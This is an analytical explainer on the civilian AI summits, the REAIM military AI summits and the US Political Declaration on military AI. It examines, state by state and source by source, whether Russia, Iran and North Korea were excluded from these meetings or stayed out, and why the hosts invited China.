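# Russia, Iran and North Korea outside the AI safety summits and military AI declarations

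## What are the AI summits and the military AI declarations?

Since 2023, governments have agreed on several legally non-binding texts on artificial intelligence, through three tracks. The AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, deals with civilian AI and at first focused mostly on the dangers of the most advanced models. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in February 2023, deal with AI in armed forces. The third track is a single document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted and other governments can endorse.

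Russia, Iran and North Korea have not joined most of these texts. How much their absence matters depends partly on what a government commits to by joining and on who may join.

### The AI summit series

The British government convened and chaired the first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 ministers, company executives, academics and people from civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The host decided whom to invite, as there was no membership to apply for. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page listed confirmed attendees only from 31 October, the day before the summit began.

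Later hosts have had much the same freedom. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as still informally governed, with an ad hoc secretariat and an agenda that each host sets. South Korea held the second summit jointly with Britain in May 2024, France held the third in February 2025 with India as co-chair, and India held the fourth in February 2026. Switzerland will hold the next one in Geneva in 2027 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

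The summits' focus has changed with the hosts. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, focuses on "frontier AI", roughly the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The attending governments warned of potential "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to identify shared risks, develop policies in response and support a scientific network.

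The Seoul summit produced two main texts. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of a small group of mostly wealthy democracies set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. They also backed cooperation between their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. A day later, ministers from a wider group affirmed the need for international cooperation on the same themes in the statement of the AI Seoul Summit (2024).

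By the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris, the emphasis had moved to access, jobs and energy, though participants still promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. The governments that endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, this time including Russia and Iran, mostly "took note" of voluntary projects: a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses, and a playbook on training workers. Only two paragraphs of the declaration cover security, and in them the endorsers recognised the importance of secure systems and of voluntary measures led by industry. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", which seems fair.

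Joining requires very little of a government, with no ratification, payment or inspection. The Bletchley text ends with a list of the countries represented at the meeting, so attending and joining were nearly the same, although New Zealand joined almost a year later, on 23 October 2024. The original group had resolved to broaden its cooperation to "further countries", but the text did not include a standing offer for any government to join.

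None of this applies to armed forces. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) opens with a note restricting it to civil uses, in line with the earlier summits. Some participants did raise military AI at Bletchley, and Britain and others responded by welcoming the work that had begun in The Hague.

### REAIM

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first REAIM summit, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). South Korea organised the second summit in September 2024. Government representatives from more than 90 states attended, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit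 2024* (2024). Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in 2026.

These gatherings are much larger than Bletchley was, but the organisers still decide who can attend. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported in *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) that the organisers excluded Russia from the Seoul meeting.

When the Government of the Netherlands (2022) called for proposals for the first REAIM summit, it chose military AI in general as the subject and left autonomous weapons to the forums that already dealt with them. The subject includes software that helps commanders decide, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and logistics. All three summits share the idea of "responsible use", which is that military AI should meet standards such as human accountability, testing and legal review.

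Each summit has produced one document, and the documents have become more practical:

- In the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), supporters undertook to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use AI. They also observed, rather candidly, that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage.
- In the Blueprint for Action from Seoul, the supporters of REAIM (2024) added more detailed principles and stressed the need to keep human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Lee, in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, a Reuters report, described it as more practical than its predecessor but still without legal force.
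- In the Pathways to Action from A Coruña, REAIM (2026) participants turned to working practice: legal reviews of new weapons, testing before use, audit trails, a responsible official in each government, and possible arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

The wording is soft even in the most practical of them. States are to "consider" risk assessments and crisis communication, and to share information only "where consistent with national security". A defence ministry could endorse the whole text and change nothing for some time without giving outsiders grounds to complain.

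The REAIM texts are formally more open than the REAIM meetings. The Call to Action ends by inviting "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, and the Blueprint invites states to join without naming any exception. Governments can also endorse later. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the endorsing governments "as of today" in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

### The Political Declaration

The US State Department launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague on 16 February 2023, during the first REAIM summit. The early version had twelve best practices, according to the news report *Responsible use of AI in the military*. A later version has ten measures. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsing states on 1 November 2023, after this revision.

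Any state could endorse this declaration. Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the summit in The Hague, "We invite all states to join us". States that endorse it get a place in further discussions. The State Department hosted their first plenary in March 2024, where they planned three working groups, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

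The ten measures read like internal rules for a defence ministry. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems. Each system should have a defined use and be rigorously tested for it. Staff should understand a system's limits well enough not to trust it blindly, and there should be a way to disengage or deactivate a system that does something unintended. Endorsing states say they "will" apply the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate" information on how they are carrying it out, and promote the measures to other countries and in other forums. This track is the clearest of the three about what an endorsing government should do.

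*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is a clause-by-clause commentary by two lawyers and policy advisers, one of whom, Shawn Steene, worked on the declaration's text at the Pentagon. They stress that the declaration adds no obligation under international law. They also explain that "military AI capabilities" covers everything from weapons to payroll and recruitment software, and that the measure on auditing concerns a state's own defence personnel and gives outsiders no right to inspect.

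### How a text that binds nobody is supposed to work

No court or inspector enforces these texts. Supporters hope the texts will influence governments indirectly, most modestly by giving them a common vocabulary. Officials who mean different things by "autonomy" will misunderstand each other, so the Political Declaration describes it as a spectrum involving a system that operates without further human intervention after activation. At Bletchley, governments went further and backed a joint scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so that later talks could start from the same facts. The gain is real but limited, because the Political Declaration's definitions only set out how the terms "may be understood".

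Concern for reputation is supposed to give states a stronger reason to comply. When a government makes a public promise, its allies, parliament and military lawyers can cite that promise against it. This is presumably why endorsing states undertake to publicise their commitment and to release information about what they have done. But this works only if others can see what the government does and the government minds their criticism. Military AI is hard for outsiders to observe, since most of the testing and oversight takes place inside classified programmes and each state chooses what to publish.

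The most ambitious hope for the declarations is that they will serve as drafts for later international rules. Negotiations in a larger forum are easier to start from wording that a few dozen governments have already accepted than from nothing. The US government presented the Political Declaration as the "beginning of a process" leading to strong international norms. REAIM participants describe their summits as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement work elsewhere. In the civilian series, several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing.

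Some of this may have begun. The UN General Assembly has adopted two resolutions, 79/239 and 80/58, on AI "in the military domain", REAIM's phrase, and the participants in A Coruña took note of both. But a shared phrase is weak evidence of influence, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are themselves only recommendations.

### Invitations, open texts and UN seats

Moving a text from a summit to the United Nations also changes who can take part. The host of an invitation-only meeting can exclude a government, whereas a government that does not endorse a text open to all states has stayed out. Even a host that refuses a government a seat may publish a document that any state can join. At the UN General Assembly, every member state has a seat and a vote without needing an invitation.

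The General Assembly handles disarmament and international security in its First Committee. The committee debates drafts and recommends resolutions to the full Assembly, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United Nations First Committee*. Objectors can vote against a text and explain why, but they cannot stop it if the majority is large enough. Disagreement is normal in the committee. In the 2023 session, the Assembly adopted 55 resolutions and one decision on the committee's recommendation, and the United Nations reported that only 21 texts passed without a vote. In the 2025 session, the full Assembly adopted one of the committee's texts by 147 votes to 5, with 26 abstentions, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

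States discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its parties held informal expert meetings on the subject from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such systems can, broadly, identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The treaty has 128 parties, far fewer than the UN has members. States outside it can attend as observers, and the group's chair consulted them separately in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026).

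The GGE decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the experts were to formulate elements of a possible "instrument" without prejudging whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records their understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", which means a state that objects to one paragraph can hold up all the others.

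States often block rules without openly vetoing them. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). In November the treaty's parties met to decide what should follow. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference agreed instead on a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. No party blocked this wording, which commits them to rather little.

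### Dates, hosts and documents

| Date | Track | Place | Host | Outcome document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM | The Hague | Netherlands, with South Korea | Call to Action |
| 16 February 2023; first endorsers announced 1 November 2023 | Political Declaration | Launched in The Hague | United States | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy |
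| 1–2 November 2023 | AI summit series | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI summit series | Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| 9–10 September 2024 | REAIM | Seoul | South Korea, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom | Blueprint for Action |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI summit series | Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
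| 2026 | REAIM | A Coruña | Spain | Pathways to Action |
| February 2026 | AI summit series | New Delhi | India | New Delhi Declaration |

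## Which of them did Russia, Iran and North Korea miss, and were they shut out?

The hosts of the first two REAIM summits, in The Hague and Seoul, did not invite Russia. This is the best documented exclusion of any of the three governments. None of the three endorsed the Political Declaration, but it was open to every state, so they were not shut out of it. For most of the other absences, the only evidence is that a government's name is missing from a list, which does not show whether it was invited.

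An absence here counts as "not invited" only if someone in a position to know has reported that the government was not invited. It counts as "stayed out" if the government was free to join and did not. All other absences are "not established", because most of the world's governments missed most of these events, and absence alone does not show that the hosts shut a country out.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

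The UK government's published list of confirmed attendees for Bletchley includes 27 governments besides the host. China, Ukraine, Israel and Saudi Arabia are on it, but Russia, Iran and North Korea are not.

The absence of Russia, Iran and North Korea from Bletchley is weak evidence that they were shut out. The UK government planned from the start to gather "a small number of countries", according to its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and about 165 of the UN's 193 members did not attend. The list of attendees also doesn't distinguish countries that declined from those Britain never invited.

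Prime Minister Rishi Sunak publicly settled the contested question of whether China was invited. "We've invited China," he said in a speech the week before the summit, as *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reported. Neither the British nor the Russian government seems to have made a comparable public statement about Russia. A British invitation to Russia would have been surprising, since Russia was twenty months into its full-scale war on Ukraine and Ukraine was attending. But that is a guess about British policy, and the guest list cannot confirm it.

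According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. The lists of attendees and signatories differ slightly, as New Zealand's late signature shows, but neither includes Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Russia, Iran and North Korea did not sign the main statements of the next two civilian summits, the ministerial statement of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and the Paris statement of February 2025. Ministers from 27 states and the European Union backed the Seoul ministerial statement, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Only ten states and the EU backed a narrower text from the same summit, on cooperation in safety science.

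The lists of signatories don't show whether South Korea, Britain or France had invited Russia, Iran or North Korea, because a missing signature doesn't prove that a country was excluded. China, for example, joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not back the Seoul ministerial statement, for reasons that Palayer and Bruun call unclear. Russia and Iran took part in the fourth summit, in New Delhi, so neither was permanently barred from the series.

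### REAIM in The Hague and Seoul

The evidence is much better for the military summits. On the second day of the meeting in The Hague in February 2023, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met behind closed doors. The organisers had not invited Russia, according to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an analysis that the online law and security journal Just Security published a month later. The journal's later preview of the Seoul summit gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as the reason.

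Fifty-seven states supported the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. At least 23 governments, including India, Brazil and South Africa, attended but did not endorse the text. An invitation would have given Russia a chance to speak, but would not have made its support likely.

The hosts of the Seoul summit left Russia out again in September 2024. AFP's report from the summit, *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), attributed this to the invasion of Ukraine. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) described it as the second consecutive time. Palayer and Bruun also report this, but they cite the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada article, so they are not a separate confirmation.

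AFP and The Korea Times, a newspaper in the host's capital, agreed on this point, though neither quoted an organiser on it. Just Security reported the same in a preview that drew on discussions with diplomats and the summit's organisers. Together, the three reports are strong evidence, though the guest list itself would be stronger.

The exclusion applied to the meetings but, at least formally, not to the Call to Action or the Blueprint. Russia could have announced its support for either text the next day, but it did not.

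However, 35 countries, including China, had negotiated and agreed the Blueprint before the Seoul summit began, according to Just Security. Other governments were free to endorse the text but could not change it. For a state that cared about the content, being left out of the negotiations mattered more than missing two days of panels and speeches.

### A Coruña

Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its Foreign Ministry said beforehand that it had invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries, which it did not name. About half came. *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, reports some 85 delegations. The Foreign Ministry's *Exteriores clausura en A Coruna el mayor debate mundial* gives a figure of more than 80, which includes international organisations as well as countries,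 so the number of governments was probably a little lower.

These numbers make it hard to tell why a country was absent from A Coruña. If Spain invited 160 countries, it left out only about 30 UN members, while at least 75 invited governments sent nobody. A randomly chosen absent country was therefore more likely to have been invited than not.

The Netherlands and South Korea had not invited Russia to the first two summits, and both were working with Spain on the third, so Russia may have been left out again. But a list of 160 was long enough to include Russia, Iran and North Korea. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published the week of the meeting, mentions "the absence of Russia" without explaining it, and predicts that some people will doubt the summit's impact because of it. The journal's articles on the earlier summits had said that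 Russia was not invited. The vaguer phrase may mean that something had changed, or only that the point did not seem worth repeating. Neither Spain nor Russia seems to have said publicly whether Russia was invited.

Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on the undated list of Pathways to Action endorsers kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which now has 45 names. Only 35 states had signed when the summit closed, according to Ermert's article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on the German technology site heise.

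### The Political Declaration

The United States had invited all states to endorse the Political Declaration, so governments that did not endorse it stayed out by choice. Their absence from Bletchley could have several explanations.

A government that stayed out may have studied the text and rejected it, disliked the idea of endorsing an American document, or never given it much thought. It is also unclear how the State Department would have responded to an endorsement from North Korea, which, as far as is publicly known, never tried to give one.

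The declaration was open to all governments, but not all of them helped write it. Steene and Jenks credit the text to officials in the US defence and state departments, "along with allies and partners". The drafters made changes to attract more governments. Some states were reluctant to support the first version because they thought its reference to AI in nuclear command and control legitimised nuclear weapons. Palayer and Bruun describe the removal of that passage as one of the main changes in the revised version of November 2023. Governments could evidently influence the wording, but only if they were on speaking terms with Washington.

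Support for the US-led declaration on military AI grew quickly and then levelled off. The first 32 states endorsed it at the start of November 2023, according to Steene and Jenks. Less than two weeks later the number was 45, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post (*US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*). In its release on the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the State Department described the United States as joining "45 endorsing states", so the total may have been 46. It was 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024. The last reported count, from Palayer and Bruun, is 58 at the end of December 2024. According to Just Security, the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, which probably explains why the count stopped rising.

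Fifty-eight is about 30 per cent of the number of UN members. Russia, Iran and North Korea stayed out along with more than 130 other states, including China. Unlike absence from an invitation-only meeting, their absence reflects a choice, though a very common one.

The declaration's meetings were less open than the declaration itself. Participants from 60 countries attended the March 2024 plenary, according to Akin Gump. Only 54 states had endorsed the declaration by then, so the State Department let in at least six that had not. Russia, Iran and North Korea could have joined the declaration, but that does not show that they could have attended a meeting before endorsing it, as those six did.

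### What about Iran and North Korea?

Most of the evidence concerns Russia. The accounts that report its exclusion from The Hague and Seoul do not discuss invitations to Iran or North Korea.

Russia may be the only one mentioned because it was the only one left out, which would mean the hosts invited Iran and North Korea. Or the hosts may have left out all three, and only Russia was mentioned because the absence of a permanent Security Council member is newsworthy, unlike North Korea's. The second reading seems to me at least as natural as the first, but neither has direct support.

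It is uncertain whether they even attended these two summits. The accounts name perhaps a dozen or two of the 80 states in The Hague and the 90 or more in Seoul. Iran is not among those named, but neither are most of the governments that attended, so the omission does not show that Iran was absent. North Korea seems unlikely to have attended the Seoul summit, which South Korea's defence ministry helped to organise. But this is an inference from relations on the peninsula, and it does not show whether Seoul sent an invitation.

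Iran and North Korea do not appear on the full lists of Bletchley attendees, A Coruña endorsers, or signatories of the AI Seoul Summit and Paris statements. They also did not join the Political Declaration. These absences are not evidence that a host excluded them.

### Two errors in circulation

Russia did not attend the 2024 summit in Seoul, although the Japan Times reported as it ended that over a third of the 96 participating countries had refused to back the Blueprint, "including military powers such as China, Russia and Israel". China, Israel and India attended without endorsing the text, according to Palayer and Bruun. The newspaper may have taken a list of important states that had not endorsed the Blueprint and assumed that all of them had attended.

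The mistake matters a good deal because it implies that Russia heard the arguments and decided against the text. Russia did not endorse the Blueprint, but it had no seat at the meeting and so could not have rejected it there.

Russia never endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, although one online encyclopedia entry counts it among some 60 states that did. The same entry says, a sentence earlier, that Russia did not participate. Just Security wrote that Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the group of supporters. A reader who relied on the encyclopedia would wrongly think that Russia had accepted the language of responsible use in 2023 and later abandoned it.

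Both errors come from confusing attendance with endorsement. Just Security made the same mistake in its preview of the Seoul summit, where it wrote that 57 states had attended the meeting in The Hague. That was the number of endorsers, and an earlier Just Security article had reported 80 states at the government roundtable.

### The record, state by state

In the table, "not established" means the known evidence does not show whether the host did not invite the government or the government declined an invitation. For the REAIM summits, the kind of absence describes absence from the meeting, not from the outcome text.

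| Event or text | State | Kind of absence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Russia | Not established | Strong that it was absent (official attendance list); no known statement on an invitation |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Iran | Not established | Strong that it was absent (same list); the list does not cover invitations |
| Bletchley, 2023 | North Korea | Not established | Same as for Iran |
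| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | Russia, Iran and North Korea | Not established | Strong that none signed the ministerial statement; signatures do not show invitations |
| Paris, 2025 | Russia, Iran and North Korea | Not established | Strong that none signed the statement; signatures do not show invitations |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Russia | Not invited | Strong: expert and press accounts agree |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Iran and North Korea | Not established, including whether they attended | Weak: accounts name only some of the participants |
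| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Russia | Not invited | Strong: several press and expert accounts agree, against one mistaken report |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Iran and North Korea | Not established, including whether they attended | Weak: accounts name only some of the participants |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Russia | Not established | Moderate that it was absent (one expert preview); strong that it did not endorse; no known statement on an invitation |
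| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Iran and North Korea | Not established, including whether they attended | Strong that neither endorsed (host's list); the host did not name the 160 countries it invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 onwards | Russia, Iran and North Korea | Free to join, stayed out | Strong: the United States invited all states to endorse, and none of the three did |

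## Why did the hosts leave them out but invite China?

British ministers said they invited China to Bletchley because a serious effort on AI safety could not leave out a leading AI power. News agencies reported that the Netherlands and South Korea left Russia out of the first two REAIM summits because it had invaded Ukraine, but no official from either host seems to have said so on the record. No host is known to have explained why Iran and North Korea were absent, and they may have been invited.

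### Britain's argument for inviting China

A week before the summit, Sunak argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Paul Scully, a technology minister, said in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2023) that the government could not keep the British public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the field. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said in an interview for City A.M.'s *UK minister* that having one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world "would not be safe".

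Britain could accept all of these arguments without trusting China. If the danger comes from the most advanced models, Britain needs some understanding with the countries whose companies build them, even unfriendly ones. PoliticsHome reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative on AI, wanted the conversation to include countries with which Britain had "profound differences".

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. She also pointed to the government's 2020 decision to remove equipment from the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reported that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

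Sunak could have agreed with everything Truss wrote about Beijing's motives and still invited China. They disagreed about whether talking to a rival about shared dangers gives it anything useful. Berry answered that the summit would cover only safety, and that Britain would not want to share technological advances with anyone but its allies.

Analysts have suggested other motives. Chatham House's commentary linked China's invitation to Britain's ambition to lead in AI regulation, and said Britain probably also wanted China in a new global research body. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) described Britain as well placed to be a bridge between Washington and Beijing. Both readings are plausible and fit what ministers said, but they are inferences.

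The UK government said much less about whom it would not invite. In a written answer about the Chinese genomics company BGI, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it said that it would limit the summit to around 100 participants and had considered national security in choosing them. This was the closest it came to publishing a test for exclusion, and it could justify almost any guest list. After the summit, a member of Parliament asked for both the invitation and attendance lists, but the government pointed only to the attendance list.

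### The two tiers at Bletchley

China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, appeared in public on the first day, when governments issued the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" representatives. China was not on Britain's list for that meeting, and Wu was not in the group photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions.

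Wu's ministry said afterwards that he had attended the second day's ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023). A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) also places him in the closed meetings, so the separation was partly for show.

The tiers also differed in what governments agreed to. The second day's agreement was to test new models before release, and Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, credited it to "like-minded governments and AI companies". Reuters reported that China did not back it. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that China had signed the testing commitment, but Sunak's wording and the Reuters report both suggest that it had not.

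Britain therefore included China only partly. It agreed a general statement about risks with its rival but kept closer cooperation for friendly countries.

### What the REAIM hosts said about Russia

Six days before the summit in The Hague, AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023) reported that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Reuters gave the same reason in a report that ThePrint published as *Dutch host first summit on 'responsible' use of AI in the military*. Neither agency attributed the reason to anyone. Both reports quote remarks that the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, made to journalists before the summit, so a Dutch official may well have given them the reason on that occasion.

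Dutch officials were more open about China, telling AFP they had invited it as a key player in technology and AI. Hoekstra publicly accused Russia of violating humanitarian law "in the most brutal way", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, but he was talking about the war and did not connect the remark to the guest list.

The Dutch government's letters to parliament do not mention the decision. In January 2023, the foreign and defence ministers wrote in the *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), a document of the Tweede Kamer (the Dutch lower house), that they wanted frameworks for military AI to be shared as widely as possible. In a June 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, they reported that the two most important players, the United States and China, had endorsed the Call to Action. They wrote that effective international regulation required a broad global dialogue, but did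 not discuss Russia.

South Korea also publicly presented its summit as open. Its officials briefed diplomats from around 90 countries in August 2024. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024) described the summit as "open to governments". Fortune (2024) reported that the organisers billed it as the "most comprehensive and inclusive platform" for the subject. AFP and DW attributed Russia's absence from Seoul to the invasion, again without naming an official.

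The hosts very likely left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine. The reports agree on this, and no host is known to have disputed them. But neither host announced a rule, so neither had to say what Russia would need to do to be invited again. A ceasefire might be enough, or a withdrawal from Ukraine, or only a change of host.

### Three possible criteria

**AI capability** explains China's invitation to Bletchley, but not the rest of the guest list. Sunak described the guests as the countries "most advanced in using" AI, but Hall and Ray note that Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines also took part. None of them was a leading AI power in 2023, whereas two Russian companies, Sber and Yandex, had already launched chatbots. Britain had good reasons to invite African and Asian governments, but their presence means that weakness in AI could not explain Russia's absence, or fully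 explain Iran's or North Korea's.

**Conduct in war** fits Russia's exclusion from REAIM better. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the hosts did not apply this test to every country. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, Israel attended the REAIM summit in Seoul, which took place eleven months into Israel's war in Gaza. Saudi Arabia, which had led a bombing campaign in Yemen, joined the pledge at Bletchley, according to Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry*.

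A host could reply that the test was narrower and excluded only countries that had invaded a neighbour to take its territory. That rule would be coherent and would separate Russia from both. It would not cover Iran or North Korea, although Iran had supplied Russia with drones for the war. If the hosts did leave those two out, they must have had another reason.

**Political alignment** can explain the guest list for the second day at Bletchley, at least as Britain presented that day, but not the lists for the first day or for REAIM, which included China. A looser version fits the invitations better. The hosts may have avoided governments that they and their allies had heavily sanctioned. This would explain why they left out Russia, Iran and North Korea but invited China, and it would fit India's later decision to include Russia and Iran. But no host has said it used such a rule, and the rule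 would not show that a sanctioned government had nothing to contribute.

The hosts probably used no fixed criterion. They seem to have weighed each government's importance against the embarrassment of having it there, and decided that China's importance outweighed the embarrassment but Russia's did not. This is normal diplomacy, but the choice of whom to invite should depend on the subject of the summit.

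### Frontier AI and military AI

The case for leaving out Russia, Iran and North Korea is strongest at a summit on frontier AI. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and no developer in the three excluded countries is known to have one near that level. The hosts published no measure of the gap, and any public comparison would miss secret military work. But training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which export controls make hard for all three countries to buy. Their governments' absence would therefore do little direct harm to an agreement on testing the leading models before release.

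Russia, Iran and North Korea matter more as possible users of other countries' models than as developers. Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and to carry out cyber-attacks. North Korea has a long record of state-backed hacking and could misuse a model released elsewhere without having a frontier laboratory of its own. The hosts of a summit about misuse therefore have some reason to be concerned about all three governments, though developers can restrict access to their models without North Korea's agreement.

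The ranking is different for military AI. Russia is fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945, and Hoekstra told journalists in 2023 that AI was already in use in that war. Three years later the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast" on military AI (carried by Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). His remark shows that the Dutch government counted Russia among the states that mattered, but it is weak evidence of what Russian systems can do, because he was also arguing that the Netherlands should develop its own military AI faster.

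Drones are the most visible example, but their significance is easy to exaggerate. Russia has fired thousands of Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine, but the basic model flies to coordinates that its operators set before launch. Producing many of these drones shows that a country can manufacture cheap weapons, not necessarily that it has advanced AI. Still, a country that already mass-produces long-range drones can add navigation or target-recognition software without training anything like a frontier model. This gives Russia and Iran an importance in military AI that they lack in frontier safety. There is less public evidence on North Korea, but it has nuclear weapons, and the discussions in The Hague included AI in nuclear command and control.

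The clearest exclusions were from the military summits. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect, since a host could reasonably leave Russia out of a small meeting on frontier models and still want it at a summit on military AI.

### Was there a good case for leaving Russia out?

Supporters of the hosts can argue that inviting Russia would have damaged the idea of "responsible use". Russia could have sent a minister to speak about human accountability while its forces attacked Ukrainian cities. Ukraine, which attended Bletchley and signed the Blueprint in Seoul, might also have refused to sit with Russia. The argument about Ukraine refusing is weaker for The Hague, which Ukraine did not attend, according to TechSpot.

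Russia's presence would also have changed what the other governments could say. At the ministerial roundtable in A Coruña, Brekelmans (2026) opened his speech, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, with the story of 117 Ukrainian-built drones taking off from hiding places inside Russia. Allies could hardly have discussed that operation frankly in front of a Russian delegation.

Fear of leaks is a less convincing explanation. The Dutch organisers put every plenary session of the first summit on YouTube, and companies demonstrated their products in A Coruña's exhibition hall. A Russian official could have learned most of what happened without attending. The closed ministerial meetings were more sensitive, but governments were unlikely to reveal military secrets in front of ministers from some 80 states.

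Obstruction would have been a greater danger at Bletchley than at REAIM. Sunak boasted that every nation represented had signed the declaration, and one hostile delegation could have denied him that. At REAIM, governments endorsed the text individually, and the Blueprint went ahead although many of the governments in Seoul did not endorse it. Russia could have slowed the drafting, but the hosts could have invited it to the summit without including it in that work.

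The case against the hosts rests largely on their own statements. Brekelmans said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each hesitates to restrict its own forces for fear of falling behind its adversaries. For European governments, Russia is the most obvious adversary, and talks without Russia cannot settle how it would respond to such restrictions. Sunak's argument for inviting China also applies to Russia if "leading AI powers" is replaced with "leading military users of AI".

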